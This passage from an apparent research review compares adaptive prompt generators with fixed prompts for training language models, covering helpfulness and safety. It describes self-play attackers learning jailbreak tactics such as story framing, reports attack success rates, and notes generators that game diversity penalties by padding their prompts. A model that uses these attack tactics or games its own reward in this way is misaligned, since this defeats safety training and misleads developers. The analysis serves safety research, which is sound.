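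Even this split slightly overstates the benefit of rewriting. The version without rewriting trained only on the selected subset, which is 2,500 prompts under the default settings, and the responder had already trained on all of them. The rewritten set had 10,000 prompts. The advantage of rewriting therefore combines the effects of unfamiliar prompts, harder prompts and four times as many of them. However, Ye and colleagues report that training for longer on a fixed set didn't match eva.

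The table's win rates come from 500 test prompts, so the difference between two rates near 60% has a standard error of about three points if the errors are independent, and somewhat less if both models do badly on the same prompts. The full 8.5-point gain is too large to be sampling error. The 2.6-point gain from selection could be sampling error, although narrow-gap seeds gave only 52.3% in the earlier test, which also suggests that the choice of seeds matters. The 0.3-point difference between eva and new human prompts is well within sampling error.

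With three other preference-training algorithms, eva's lead over new human prompts was larger:

| Algorithm | Before | eva | New human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| SPPO | 55.7% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| SimPO | 52.3% | 60.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 54.8% | 60.3% | 57.2% |

The average lead is 2.7 points. The four comparisons share a starting model, a test and a source of prompts, so they aren't independent. On AlpacaEval 2, eva ranged from 0.4 points behind to 1.5 points ahead. These results suggest that rewrites of old prompts did at least as well as new human prompts, which is useful to a developer who has no more human prompts.

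eva had two advantages over the human prompts in this comparison. The first was that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much stronger model than the responder, wrote its prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini's rewrites of uniformly chosen seeds scored 57.5%, below the human prompts. The second was that eva chose its seeds by reward gap, whereas the new human prompts were used without such selection. Xiao and colleagues got better results from the easiest 30% of UltraFeedback than from all of it, so 10,000 well-chosen human prompts, which nobody tested, might have beaten both versions in the table.

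It is also unclear whether the timing of eva's prompts mattered. When Ye and colleagues trained the original model from scratch on the old and rewritten prompts together, it reached 59.8%, almost the same as when it was trained on one set after the other. A developer might therefore be able to generate good prompts once and use them as a fixed set.

### The human-prompt run that fell to 47%

Ye and colleagues also trained for more rounds, using 10,000, 20,000 or 60,000 prompts per round. Every eva run begins with one round on human prompts, so the two kinds of run have the same first-round score. The table gives Arena-Hard win rates.

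| Prompts per round | Kind of run | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | human prompts | 51.6% | 59.8% | 61.2% | – |
| 10,000 | eva | 51.6% | 60.1% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| 20,000 | human prompts | 53.2% | 47.0% | 46.8% | – |
| 20,000 | eva | 53.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| 60,000 | human prompts | 58.9% | – | – | – |
| 60,000 | eva | 58.9% | 59.6% | 61.9% | – |

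At 20,000 prompts per round, eva leads fixed prompts by more than 12 points, but the training schedule may explain the gap. In the bottom half of the table, training on the whole UltraFeedback collection scored 58.9% in a single round of 60,000 prompts and 46.8% after three rounds of 20,000. The prompts were the same, so something about the schedule lowered the score by 12 points.

Ye and colleagues suspect that the collapse comes from a loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn the longer it trains. They think eva's changing prompts may protect against this. eva did avoid the collapse, which is useful in practice. But training on human prompts in rounds of 10,000 avoided it too, and a developer who saw the score drop from 53% to 47% would change the settings or keep the earlier model.

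The best human-prompt run, which is a better comparison, scored 61.2% after three rounds and 30,000 human prompts. eva scored 62.0% after three rounds with 10,000 human prompts and two sets of rewrites, so it again tied, using a third of the human data. Its fourth round added only 0.2 points. Ye and colleagues describe diminishing gains as a general problem when the answers come from an earlier version of the responder, and suggest moving to online training.

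### Half as many prompts online

For online training, Ye and colleagues used RLOO:

| Training prompts | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 human | 52.6% | 54.2% |
| 10,000 in total, with eva | 57.3% | 55.0% |
| 20,000 in total, with eva | 60.5% | 57.1% |
| 30,000 in total, with eva | 62.4% | 61.0% |
| 60,000 human | 62.7% | 62.9% |

eva nearly matched 60,000 human prompts on Arena-Hard with half as many prompts in total and a sixth as many written by people. On AlpacaEval 2 it stayed about two points behind.

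The table has no row for 30,000 human prompts, which this comparison needs to be a test at equal size. If that many human prompts also reached 62%, the only advantage of eva's rewrites would be their lower cost. At 10,000 prompts the totals are equal, and eva leads by 4.7 points on Arena-Hard and 0.8 on AlpacaEval 2. Fewer than half of the prompts in that eva run can have been rewrites, because the warm-up phase uses only originals and later batches are half original. A lead of nearly five points from such a small change is impressive if it's real, but it comes from one run.

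The share of rewrites in each mixed batch seems to matter little. When Ye and colleagues varied it, the win rate after 30,000 prompts was 61.3% with a quarter rewrites, 62.4% with half and 62.0% with three quarters.

### Longer answers

Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, and eva's responder wrote longer ones. On Arena-Hard, answers averaged 544 tokens (the unit is probably tokens) for the original model, 651 after ordinary DPO and 733 after a round of eva. Across the 16 models in the multi-round offline experiments, answer length and win rate have a correlation of 0.93. Answers also got shorter in the human-prompt run that collapsed, from 625 to 564, while those in the matching eva runs stayed near 800.

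A correlation can't show that length caused the wins, since better training could produce both longer and better answers. AlpacaEval 2 allows a more direct check by reporting win rates with and without a correction for length. One round of offline eva raised the uncorrected rate from 51.7% to 55.5% but the corrected rate only from 55.0% to 55.4%, so correcting for length removes nearly all of the offline gain on that test.

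Answer length doesn't explain all of these results. After two rounds of 10,000 prompts, responders trained on human prompts and on eva's rewrites gave answers of similar length (718 and 733), so the tie between them stands. The online gain also remains after correcting for length, with a rise from 54.2% to 61.0% in the previous table. Length casts the most doubt on the large gap at 20,000 prompts per round, where the two responders' answers differed in length by more than 200.

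### Static attacks against self-play

Safety training is a different test, since the usual alternative to an adaptive attacker is a fixed set of harmful requests. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with a responder trained by the same reinforcement learning algorithm on static prompts. These results are for Qwen2.5-14B, and both versions include the added supervised training. Lower numbers are better for attacks, and higher numbers are better for everything else.

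| Test | Original | Static prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks | 74.2% | 50.5% | **37.2%** |
| WildGuardTest disguised attacks | 16.9% | 12.2% | **8.0%** |
| HarmBench attacks | 13.1% | 8.4% | **6.4%** |
| "Do Anything Now" attacks | 21.7% | **10.4%** | 10.6% |
| Harmful XSTest prompts refused | 89.0% | **91.8%** | 91.5% |
| Disguised harmless prompts answered | **99.2%** | 98.8% | 96.9% |
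| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 95.6% | **96.9%** | 96.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 36.9% | 35.5% | **38.1%** |
| IFEval | **80.4%** | 74.6% | 74.3% |

Static training accounts for about two thirds of the improvement on WildJailbreak and HarmBench and for all of it on "Do Anything Now". Self-play adds a clear further reduction on the three other sets of attacks. On plain harmful requests, which the original model already refused most of the time, the two methods perform almost equally well.

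Results for the other four models were similar but weaker. Self-play had a lower WildJailbreak attack success rate than static training with all four, by 5 to 19 points. On HarmBench it did better with two and very slightly worse with the other two. Static training was slightly better against "Do Anything Now" attacks with three of the four, and it answered more disguised harmless prompts with all four. In the Llama model without refusals, 89% of those prompts were answered after static training and 81% after self-play. Part of self-play's advantage may therefore come from refusing more prompts that look suspicious. In the 14-billion-parameter model this drawback was small, with self-play answering about two points fewer of the harmless prompts while 13 fewer attacks in every hundred succeeded.

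Self-play's lead appears on the tests that WildGuard grades. WildGuard also supplied the training rewards, so the lead may partly reflect learning to satisfy that classifier. According to Liu and colleagues, four of the collections ("Do Anything Now", XSTest, OR-Bench and StrongREJECT) come with their own labels and don't rely on a safety classifier. On the harmful prompts in all four, the two 14-billion-parameter models are within one point of each other. This is limited evidence against self-play, because the static version also trained on WildGuard's rewards, and three of the four labelled collections consist of plain requests that leave little room for improvement. But "Do Anything Now" prompts are disguised, and self-play has no lead there.

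A more serious problem is that the responder in the static version apparently trained on plain requests only, judging by Liu and colleagues' description of the data. They took their training prompts from the two plain parts of WildJailbreak and kept the disguised parts for testing. In self-play, the generator disguised half of the training prompts, but the static version had no active generator. If the static prompts were all plain, the experiment compares training with and without disguises, and provides little evidence about whether the disguises need to adapt. A better control would train on a fixed set of disguised attacks, which WildJailbreak has in large numbers.

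Liu and colleagues ran the automated attackers PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming only on the original models and the self-play versions, so these tests don't compare self-play with training on a fixed prompt set. Adaptive training should have its clearest advantage in this kind of test, where the search adapts to the model under attack.

Self-play adds a modest amount of training time. Without supervised training, it took 44% longer than static training on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen and 47% longer on Llama. This is consistent with its 50% more training examples, since the model also learns from the prompts it writes as the generator. When both versions included supervised training, self-play took 15% longer on Qwen and the same time on Llama.

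### SCOPE against 9,000 curated prompts

Kwan and colleagues compared models trained with SCOPE, whose generator writes tasks from Wikipedia articles, to the same models trained by GRPO on about 9,000 curated prompts from an existing collection. Both versions used a copy of the starting model to grade answers. The curated prompts came with rubrics from a stronger model.

| Model | Open-ended tests: SCOPE | Curated | Short factual questions: SCOPE | Curated |
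|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 33.4 | 59.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1 | 41.5 | 61.8 | 60.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 38.5 | 39.0 | 49.2 | 48.6 |

The self-written tasks work about as well as prompts that people and a stronger model prepared. SCOPE leads in five of the six comparisons, though mostly by small margins.

Creative writing, one of eight tests, has a large effect on the open-ended averages. SCOPE beat the curated prompts on it by 7.4 points with Qwen3 and 5.9 with OLMo. Without that test, SCOPE leads by 1.3 points with Qwen2.5 and 0.8 with Qwen3, and trails by 1.4 with OLMo. The likely cause is coverage, since SCOPE's generator writes four kinds of task, including writing tasks, while more than half of the curated prompts came from collections about search and scientific literature. When Kwan and colleagues removed any one of the four kinds from Qwen3's training, its average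 fell to between 40.0 and 41.5, no better than with the curated set. A developer could get some of the same benefit by adding a few thousand writing prompts to the fixed collection.

The search tool may also give SCOPE an advantage. SCOPE's tasks come from the same Wikipedia collection that the responder searches, so the collection contains the missing facts. It dates from 2018, so it may not contain the answer to a curated question about recent research.

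A model trained on curated prompts can still win by a wide margin on the work those prompts were meant for. DR Tulu, also built on Qwen3-8B, trained on about the same number of curated prompts, but it first learned to imitate stronger models and had a stronger judge throughout. Kwan and colleagues tested it with SCOPE's search tool in place of its own. It scored 70.1 on their main test of research reports, against 57.6 for SCOPE. On creative writing it scored 4.4, far below the untrained model's 24.9. The two models' averages were still close, at 44.1 for DR Tulu and 43.1 for SCOPE. Too much else differed for this to be a test of prompts, but it shows that the mix of tests can decide which method comes out ahead.

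### Must the generator keep learning?

SCOPE also provides the cleanest test of a frozen generator. Kwan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for one round as usual, then split the run into two branches. The generator kept learning in one branch, while in the other it stopped learning but still wrote new tasks for the responder.

| | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended average, learning generator | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 |
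| Open-ended average, frozen generator | 39.7 | 39.9 | 40.5 |

The responder gained 3.4 points with the learning generator and 0.8 with the frozen one. The frozen generator's tasks were new every round, so new data alone can't explain the difference. The rubric scores during training suggest that the frozen generator helped less because the responder outgrew its tasks. The responder's average score rose to 0.71 by the third round with the frozen generator, but stayed close to the target of 0.5 with the learning one (0.53, 0.50 and 0.48 in the three rounds).

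Kwan and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that task difficulty has to keep up with the model being trained, which is slightly different from their conclusion that the generator has to keep evolving. Training the generator is one way to keep tasks hard enough. eva's default rewriter never learns, yet its responder improved for several rounds because eva chose new seeds as the scores changed. SCOPE's frozen generator could perhaps have kept up with an instruction to write harder tasks, or with a stricter filter that discarded tasks with average scores above 0.6. A comparison with those simpler methods would show whether updating the generator's weights is worthwhile.

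Evidence from the other methods is mixed. Continued learning helped AdvGame on WildJailbreak but hardly at all on HarmBench. Wei and colleagues' bug-writing generator did about as well without the success rate in its reward. Self-RedTeam has no frozen-generator version, and its most comparable run removes the generator entirely.

### Compute, seeds and model size

Adaptive prompts take extra computation, and none of these experiments gave the fixed-prompt runs the same amount. An offline round of eva scores six answers to each of 10,000 old prompts to choose its seeds, then six answers to each of 10,000 new prompts. This requires up to 120,000 answers plus Gemini's rewrites, compared with 60,000 answers for a round on new human prompts. Other uses of extra computation can help too. When Ye and colleagues had the responder rewrite the best answer in each pair before training, the win rate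 rose from 60.1% to 61.9%, as much as a second round of eva added.

The imbalance is greater in SCOPE. By its published settings, training the generator for one round takes up to about 82,000 answers from the responder to measure how hard the tasks are, while the responder's own training uses about 41,000. Kwan and colleagues acknowledge the overhead, which limited them to models of seven and eight billion parameters. They argue that it may be justified once a developer has used up the available human data. That is reasonable, but then the right comparison is with a fixed-prompt run that uses three times the computation, for instance with more answers per prompt.

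Variation between training runs is another weak point. eva's results come from one random seed. For the Llama model without refusals, Liu and colleagues report a WildJailbreak attack rate of 24.0%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points across eight checkpoints. Self-play's 19-point lead over static training in that model is large compared with this standard deviation. Its leads of five points in the ordinary Llama and eight points in Qwen 7B would fall within one such standard deviation if they came from single checkpoints.

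All the responders had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use. Adaptive prompts could help larger models either more or less. A stronger model learns what it can from a fixed set sooner, which favors using a generator. But Xiao and colleagues found that the difference between training on easy and hard prompts nearly disappears in stronger models, which would make the choice of prompts less important.

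### Outside tests and use in production

No outside group seems to have repeated eva's main experiments. When Ye and colleagues published, their code, generated prompts and trained models were still awaiting approval for release. The closest thing to an independent test is Kim and colleagues' version of eva, which they adapted to rubrics. It beat fixed prompts with fixed rubrics by only half a point and did no better than fixed prompts with adaptive rubrics. Because Kim and colleagues used a much smaller responder and changed how eva works, their result doesn't refute the original, but it doesn't support a gain of eight points either.

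Paulus and colleagues used Self-RedTeam's public code to train their own Llama model. Their version answered far fewer disguised harmless prompts than the original, so results can vary a lot between groups. They didn't repeat the comparison against static prompts.

The clearest case in production is OpenAI's use of its self-play attacker, GPT-Red, in training GPT-5.6. This shows that a leading laboratory considers an adaptive attacker worth having for safety. But OpenAI's decision is not a controlled comparison, and it isn't evidence for eva or SCOPE, which aim at general helpfulness.

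### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would start every run from the same model, with the same judge and algorithm, and change one thing at a time:

| Run | Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Old human prompts, chosen by current scores | Old human prompts at random | Selection |
| A frozen generator's rewrites of random seeds | Old human prompts at random | New data |
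| A learning generator's rewrites of well-chosen seeds | A frozen generator's rewrites of well-chosen seeds | Learning |
| The better of those two generators | New human prompts, also chosen by current scores | Whether a generator can replace people |
| Any adaptive run | A fresh model trained on that run's recorded prompts in shuffled order | Timing |

The last comparison would take little compute and tell us the most. If a fresh model learns just as much from the recorded prompts, the generator has produced a good fixed set, and the timing of the prompts didn't matter. Developers could then build such a set once, inspect it and share it. If the recorded prompts work badly, or work only for a model much like the original responder, then prompts do have to adapt to the learner.

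Each run would get the same total compute, including what the generator and judge use. The researchers would tune each run separately, because eva's 20,000-prompt comparison shows that a bad schedule can ruin a baseline. They would repeat the generator runs with a copy of the responder as the rewriter, to separate the benefit of adaptation from that of a strong rewriter. In the safety version, the fixed set would contain disguised attacks, and the researchers would search every finished model for weaknesses using an attack method that no run had trained on.

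The tests would need to be much larger than Arena-Hard. Detecting a 2.6-point difference four times out of five takes about 5,600 test prompts for each model if the errors are independent, and each run would also need several random seeds. Blind human ratings of a sample of answers, matched for length, would guard against the biases of model judges. The fixed-prompt run would have to continue until, for most prompts, all the responder's answers earned nearly equal rewards. The argument for a generator is that fixed prompts eventually stop providing a useful training signal, and a short experiment could end before that happens.

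## Why generators repeat themselves, and what prevents it

Most generators are rewarded for each prompt separately, so training shifts probability toward whatever kind of prompt scores highest, as it did in GPO without the diversity term. A KL penalty may do little to slow this shift. Two papers that build on R-Zero, the loop in which a model invents maths questions for a copy of itself, set the penalty's strength, β, to 0.01. At that strength, if two kinds of question start out equally likely and one earns 0.05 more reward, the optimal generator writes it about 150 times as often as the other. Training stops well short of that optimum but moves toward it.

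R-Zero penalizes repeated wording within a batch, but a generator can avoid the penalty by rewording the same problem. Li, He and colleagues (*R-Diverse*, 2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base and found that the penalty fell while the questions' solution methods grew more alike. They also had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones, and told it to treat two questions as duplicates if they used the same technique. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Because this definition of a duplicate is broad, the rise is more informative than the level.

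The responder's average on seven maths tests also fell, from a peak of 49.1% after three rounds to 42.9% after five, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6%. The eight-billion-parameter version declined much less, from 54.7% to 53.1%.

Most measurements of this problem come from maths and coding loops, where a question has a checkable answer and a recognizable method. A request for advice has neither, so the numbers may not apply to preference training. The incentive to repeat prompts still applies, because it comes from scoring prompts one at a time.

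### What diversity measures miss

R-Zero's penalty uses BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences. Self-BLEU applies the same idea to a set of texts by comparing each one with the others. A simplified version counts how many of a new prompt's word pairs also occur in an old prompt. Suppose the old prompt is "A farm has hens and goats. There are 20 heads and 56 legs. How many goats?"

| New prompt | Shared word pairs | Method needed |
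|---|---|---|
| A garage holds bikes and cars. Someone counts 20 vehicles and 56 wheels. How many cars? | 2 of 15 (13%) | The same two equations |
| A farm has hens and goats. There are 20 heads and 56 legs. How many legs per head? | 14 of 17 (82%) | One division |

A penalty on shared wording would penalize a prompt that reuses old wording but needs a new method, and miss one that repeats an old method in new wording. Li and colleagues call this a surface illusion of diversity. They also describe a local illusion, in which each batch is varied but every round repeats the same mixture. A penalty computed only on the current batch can't detect this repetition.

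Embeddings catch more paraphrases. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are. But embeddings reflect subject matter as well as method, so the farm and the garage may still look different. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) similarly warns that attacks with varied embeddings need not vary in style or type of risk.

The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number of different texts. For two prompts with cosine similarity *s*, it is

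$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1+s}{2}\ln\tfrac{1+s}{2} \;-\; \tfrac{1-s}{2}\ln\tfrac{1-s}{2}\Big)$$

This gives 2 for unrelated prompts, 1 for identical ones and 1.38 when *s* is 0.8. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) tracked the Vendi score and other measures through five rounds of R-Zero. Nearly all the fall in the Vendi score happened between the first and second rounds. At the same time, the eight-billion-parameter responder's average success rate on the questions rose from 71% to 92%, so most of them had become too easy to be useful. Self-BLEU stayed flat throughout, as did the share of questions that were far from every earlier question in embedding space, so a measure based on embeddings won't necessarily detect the problem.

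Variety in wording and variety in meaning can also diverge outside maths. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that a word-level measure of diversity held steady or rose during later training while the meanings of models' outputs became less varied. Its tasks included creative writing, but it studied answers rather than generated prompts.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tracked it in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a system in which one model writes coding problems and solves them. Entropy fell during training, but in a three-billion-parameter model it stayed higher when the generator role was not trained. The paper suggests that training both roles doubles the pressure on the shared model. The generator's entropy also stayed above the responder's.

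High entropy doesn't prove that the problems vary, since a generator can spread probability over many wordings of the same task. Freezing the generator also has a drawback, because the responder can outgrow its tasks, as happened in SCOPE. Chae and colleagues also tried rewarding problems that the responder solves half the time. This hardly affected entropy and lowered validation accuracy by 2%, so aiming for the right difficulty does not by itself keep a generator's problems varied.

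### Penalizing similarity

The simplest remedy subtracts a similarity score from the generator's reward. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, compare each new successful attack with a pool of earlier ones, using both Self-BLEU and cosine similarity. They pass each score *s* through the function

$$y(s) = e^{ks} - 1, \qquad k = \ln\tfrac{11}{6}$$

and subtract a weighted sum of the two results. A similarity of 0.5 gives 0.35, and a similarity of 1 gives 0.83, so close copies pay more than proportionally. The printed formulas put a minus sign in front of the similarities, which would reward repetition if taken literally, but Tan and colleagues describe the term as a penalty.

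After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 responder fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, with little change in maths or coding ability. These results come from the whole system, which also attacks several models at once and keeps retraining the judge, so they don't isolate the effect of the diversity penalty. Comparing GPO with and without its diversity term gives clearer evidence that such a penalty can make the responder safer.

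Generators can easily game similarity penalties. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024), the attacker raised its diversity score by adding arbitrary text to its attacks. The remedy was a length penalty and a reward that multiplies success, diversity and the other terms together. If success scores 0.9 and diversity 0.1, the product is 0.09, whereas the sum would be 1.0. The length term never falls below 0.5, because rewards too close to zero hurt training.

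An attacker trained with a novelty reward may still cover only a narrow range of harms. *Active Attacks* (2025) shows examples in which such attackers ended up writing prompts from a single category of harm.

### Remembering past prompts and comparing skills

R-Diverse addresses both illusions. To compare skills, it converts each question into a short program and compares the programs:

1. A coding model writes a Python function that solves the question. The prompt for this step forbids comments, moves the numbers into the function's arguments and replaces names such as "apples" with letters.
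2. A second model turns the code into an embedding.
3. The cosine similarity of two embeddings measures how alike the solution methods are.

The farm and garage questions should produce almost the same program, so rewording no longer helps. R-Diverse uses this similarity within each batch and also against a memory of suitable questions from all earlier rounds. If $s_{\max}$ is a new question's similarity to the closest stored question and $s_{\text{mean}}$ is its average similarity to all of them, the memory penalty is

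$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\; s_{\max} - 0.5) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\; s_{\text{mean}} - 0.25)$$

For a question with a closest-match similarity of 0.8 and an average similarity of 0.35, the penalty is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, which is large compared with the difficulty reward, which never exceeds 0.5 in this version. The closest-match term discourages copies, while the average term discourages questions from areas the generator has already covered heavily. Old questions make up 30% of the responder's training set so that it doesn't forget them as the subject matter shifts.

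Duplicates fell from 59% to 53% over five rounds instead of rising, and the responder kept improving:

| Version, Qwen3-4B-Base | Average on seven maths tests |
|---|---|
| R-Zero, after three rounds | 49.1% |
| R-Diverse, after five rounds | 52.6% |
| Without the memory | 49.6% |
| Without skill-level comparison | 50.5% |
| Without replaying old questions | 51.2% |

The memory appears to matter most, but the differences between these versions are small compared with the noise. The full system's score on AIME 2025, a 30-question test, rose from 2.2% in the second round to 16.0% in the fourth. That change alone raises the seven-test average by two points. The steady improvement over five rounds, in two sizes of model, is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

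A simpler kind of memory counts visits. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, embeds about 12,500 existing maths problems and divides them into 128 clusters. Each new question goes to its nearest cluster, and the generator earns

$$\text{difficulty score} \times \big(1 + 5\,e^{-n_c/\bar n}\big)$$

where $n_c$ is a running count of recent questions in that cluster and $\bar n$ is the average over all clusters. The difficulty score is 1 when three quarters of the responder's answers agree. It declines on either side and is zero when fewer than half or more than 90% agree. At the ideal difficulty, a question in an unvisited cluster earns 6, one in an averagely visited cluster earns 2.8, and one in a cluster with three times the average earns 1.2. Multiplying means that a question of unsuitable difficulty earns nothing, however rare its cluster.

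The counts carry over between rounds, and each new generator starts as a copy of the latest responder, so habits from earlier rounds don't accumulate. The responder beat R-Zero's by 4.0 points on AMC, a set of high-school competition problems, and by 3.7 on Minerva Math. The generator can still keep reusing the same template within a cluster.

### Removing words at random

Vocabulary dropout leaves the reward alone and makes it harder for the generator to reuse the same phrases. Dineen and colleagues add it to R-Zero as follows:

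1. Before each batch, keep each token in the vocabulary with probability α, and always keep the tokens that the output format needs.
2. Give every other token a probability of zero, and have the generator write its questions with what remains.
3. Calculate the learning update over the full vocabulary, then draw a new random selection for the next batch.

The same procedure applies when the generator writes the responder's training questions. If a template depends on ten particular tokens with no substitutes, all ten are available in only about 6% of batches at α = 0.75. Because the available tokens keep changing, the generator can't rely on a fixed set of replacements either.

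| Model | Vocabulary kept | Vendi score, all five rounds | Responder's average on six maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 52.1 | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | – | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75% | 70.2 | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 42.2 | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | – | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% | 57.2 | 43.8% |

At 75% dropout, the Vendi score rose by about 35% in both models, but the smaller responder got worse, perhaps because the small generator wrote poorer questions when so many words were missing. More varied questions are therefore not always better for learning. In both models, dropout also made the generator's own answers less reliable.

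The larger model's gain of 4.4 points calls for some caution because more than 80% of it comes from three tests with only 100 questions between them. The average gain on the three larger tests is 1.5 points. Two other methods, which restrain the updates that reduce entropy fastest, gained about two points while hardly changing the questions' length, vocabulary or use of numbers. Some of the benefit may therefore come from steadier training rather than more varied questions.

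Dineen and colleagues also tested the questions outside the loop. They took the final questions from the eight-billion-parameter runs, kept those whose answers an outside model confirmed, and trained fresh four-billion-parameter models on them. The model trained on dropout questions averaged 41.3%, against 38.2% for the one trained on ordinary R-Zero questions. This is better evidence that dropout improves the questions themselves.

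Raising the generator's sampling temperature, a more familiar way to get varied text, failed because the generator couldn't produce a full batch of valid questions at temperatures of 1.5 or above. Dropout has also worked only in a narrow range of settings so far. It lowered the score from 38.8% to 37.4% when an eight-billion-parameter generator trained a four-billion-parameter responder, and it didn't help a small instruction-tuned model. Preference training normally starts from instruction-tuned models, so dropout may not help there either.

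### An opponent that keeps adapting

When a responder learns to resist an attack, the generator gets less reward for that attack, which should push it toward new ones. Liu and colleagues tested this in Self-RedTeam by training one attacker against a fixed responder and another through self-play. GPT-4o then labelled about 250 attacks from each attacker with one of 35 tactics.

The attacker with a fixed opponent put 86.3% of its attacks into a single tactic, embedding the request in a detailed story. Under self-play, the most common tactic, softening the request's wording, accounted for 29.8%. Liu and colleagues summarize each distribution by its effective number of tactics:

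$$2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic *i*. Five equally common tactics would give 5. The result was 1.9 for the fixed opponent and 4.6 for self-play. Among rewrites of harmless seeds alone, the gap was smaller, about 3.3 against 4.9. The fixed-opponent attacker also had varied seeds to work from, so varied subjects don't guarantee varied tactics.

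Two other results complicate the picture. In *Active Attacks*, an adapting target led the attacker to prompts from six of eleven categories of harm. But Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that an attacker can narrow even while its opponent learns. Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker on success alone, with two updates for each update of a smaller responder. For each of 26 harmful requests *b*, the attacker wrote eight attacks, and $d_b$ is the average cosine distance between them. The share of the original variety that remains is

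$$\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}$$

After 24 attacker updates, variety had fallen to between 0.61 and 0.63 times its original level in all three runs. Meanwhile, the attacker's success rate against the original responder rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times the original level, so a shorter experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion.

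Tava compares several attacks on the same request, while Liu and colleagues compare attacks on many requests. This difference may matter less than how quickly the opponent adapts. In Tava's runs, the typical success rate against the current responder rose from about 4% to 40%, so the attacker's favourite methods kept working. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's success declined as the responder improved. An adapting opponent probably encourages variety only if it adapts quickly enough to make old attacks fail.

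It is less clear that varied attacks made the responder safer. The attacker with a fixed opponent never trained a responder, so there is no safety score to compare with its 86.3%. Self-play without hidden reasoning allows a rougher comparison. It produced the least varied attacks in the run that Liu and colleagues plot, yet with Qwen2.5 3B, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against this version only 31.6% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the version with reasoning. It also refused more harmless prompts. Reasoning changes the responder as well as the attacker, so this isn't a clean test, but attack variety clearly isn't the only thing that determines safety.

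### Which remedies treat the cause

Generators repeat themselves because their reward doesn't depend on how often they have already written the same kind of prompt. R-Diverse's memory and Mishra's visit counts change this by giving the tenth prompt of one kind a lower reward than the first. Both depend on a good definition of "the same kind". With R-Zero's word-level definition, the generator keeps writing the same problem with a different story.

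A responder that keeps learning can lower the reward for old prompts without anyone having to define repetition, but this doesn't always stop the generator from repeating itself. R-Zero's responder learns throughout training, and its generator still repeats itself. A likely reason is that a generator rewarded for questions the responder gets right half the time can make the same kind of question harder, as with the ever longer multiplications. An attacker in a safety game needs a different disguise once the old one stops working, so adaptation prevents repetition better in safety games than in maths loops.

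Vocabulary dropout reduces repetition without removing its cause, because the generator is still rewarded whenever it manages to write the template it overuses. A different approach is to assign the subject from outside, which limits what the generator can choose. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, reports that specifying the domain, the number of tools and the format was essential to keep its generator from collapsing. In preference training, eva's seeds and SCOPE's documents constrain the generator in a similar way, but Liu and colleagues' single-tactic attacker shows that seeds prevent repetition only in the features they fix.

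Developers can also filter what the responder sees. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that a strict filter on generated tasks kept self-play stable under every reward tested, and that no reward kept it stable without one. Removing near-duplicates before training would similarly protect the responder from repetition, but it can't supply the kinds of prompt the generator has stopped writing.

R-Diverse, Mishra's method and vocabulary dropout all beat R-Zero, but these results don't show which is best because each paper used its own tests and its own R-Zero runs. Two of the methods also rely on features of maths that preference training lacks. For example, a request for a condolence letter can't be turned into a short Python function, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work where tasks are hard to formalize.

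A language model could instead label the skill or tactic in each prompt, as GPT-4o did for Self-RedTeam, and the generator could then get a higher reward for rare labels. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* already rewards attackers for variety in attack style and type of risk. For ordinary requests, a developer would first need a list of skills, and the generator could still repeat itself within any one skill.

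## Why generators drift toward invalid or useless prompts, and what prevents it

A generator can avoid repeating itself and still write prompts that teach the responder nothing. Its reward usually depends on how the responder's answers score, and bad prompts can produce the same scores as good ones. The examples in this table are invented:

| Fault | Example | Why the generator still earns reward |
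|---|---|---|
| Ill-posed question | "A train leaves at noon and travels 120 km. When does it arrive?" | The responder has to guess the speed, so its answers disagree |
| Generic task | An article about one bridge leads to "Discuss how infrastructure affects communities" | A general essay meets some of the criteria by luck |
| Changed meaning | A harmless seed about opening your own front door becomes a request for help with a burglary | The responder refuses, which counts as refusing a harmless request |
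| Hard but useless task | A theorem whose conclusion is a long chain of alternatives joined by "or" | The responder proves it only occasionally |

### Why ambiguity looks like difficulty

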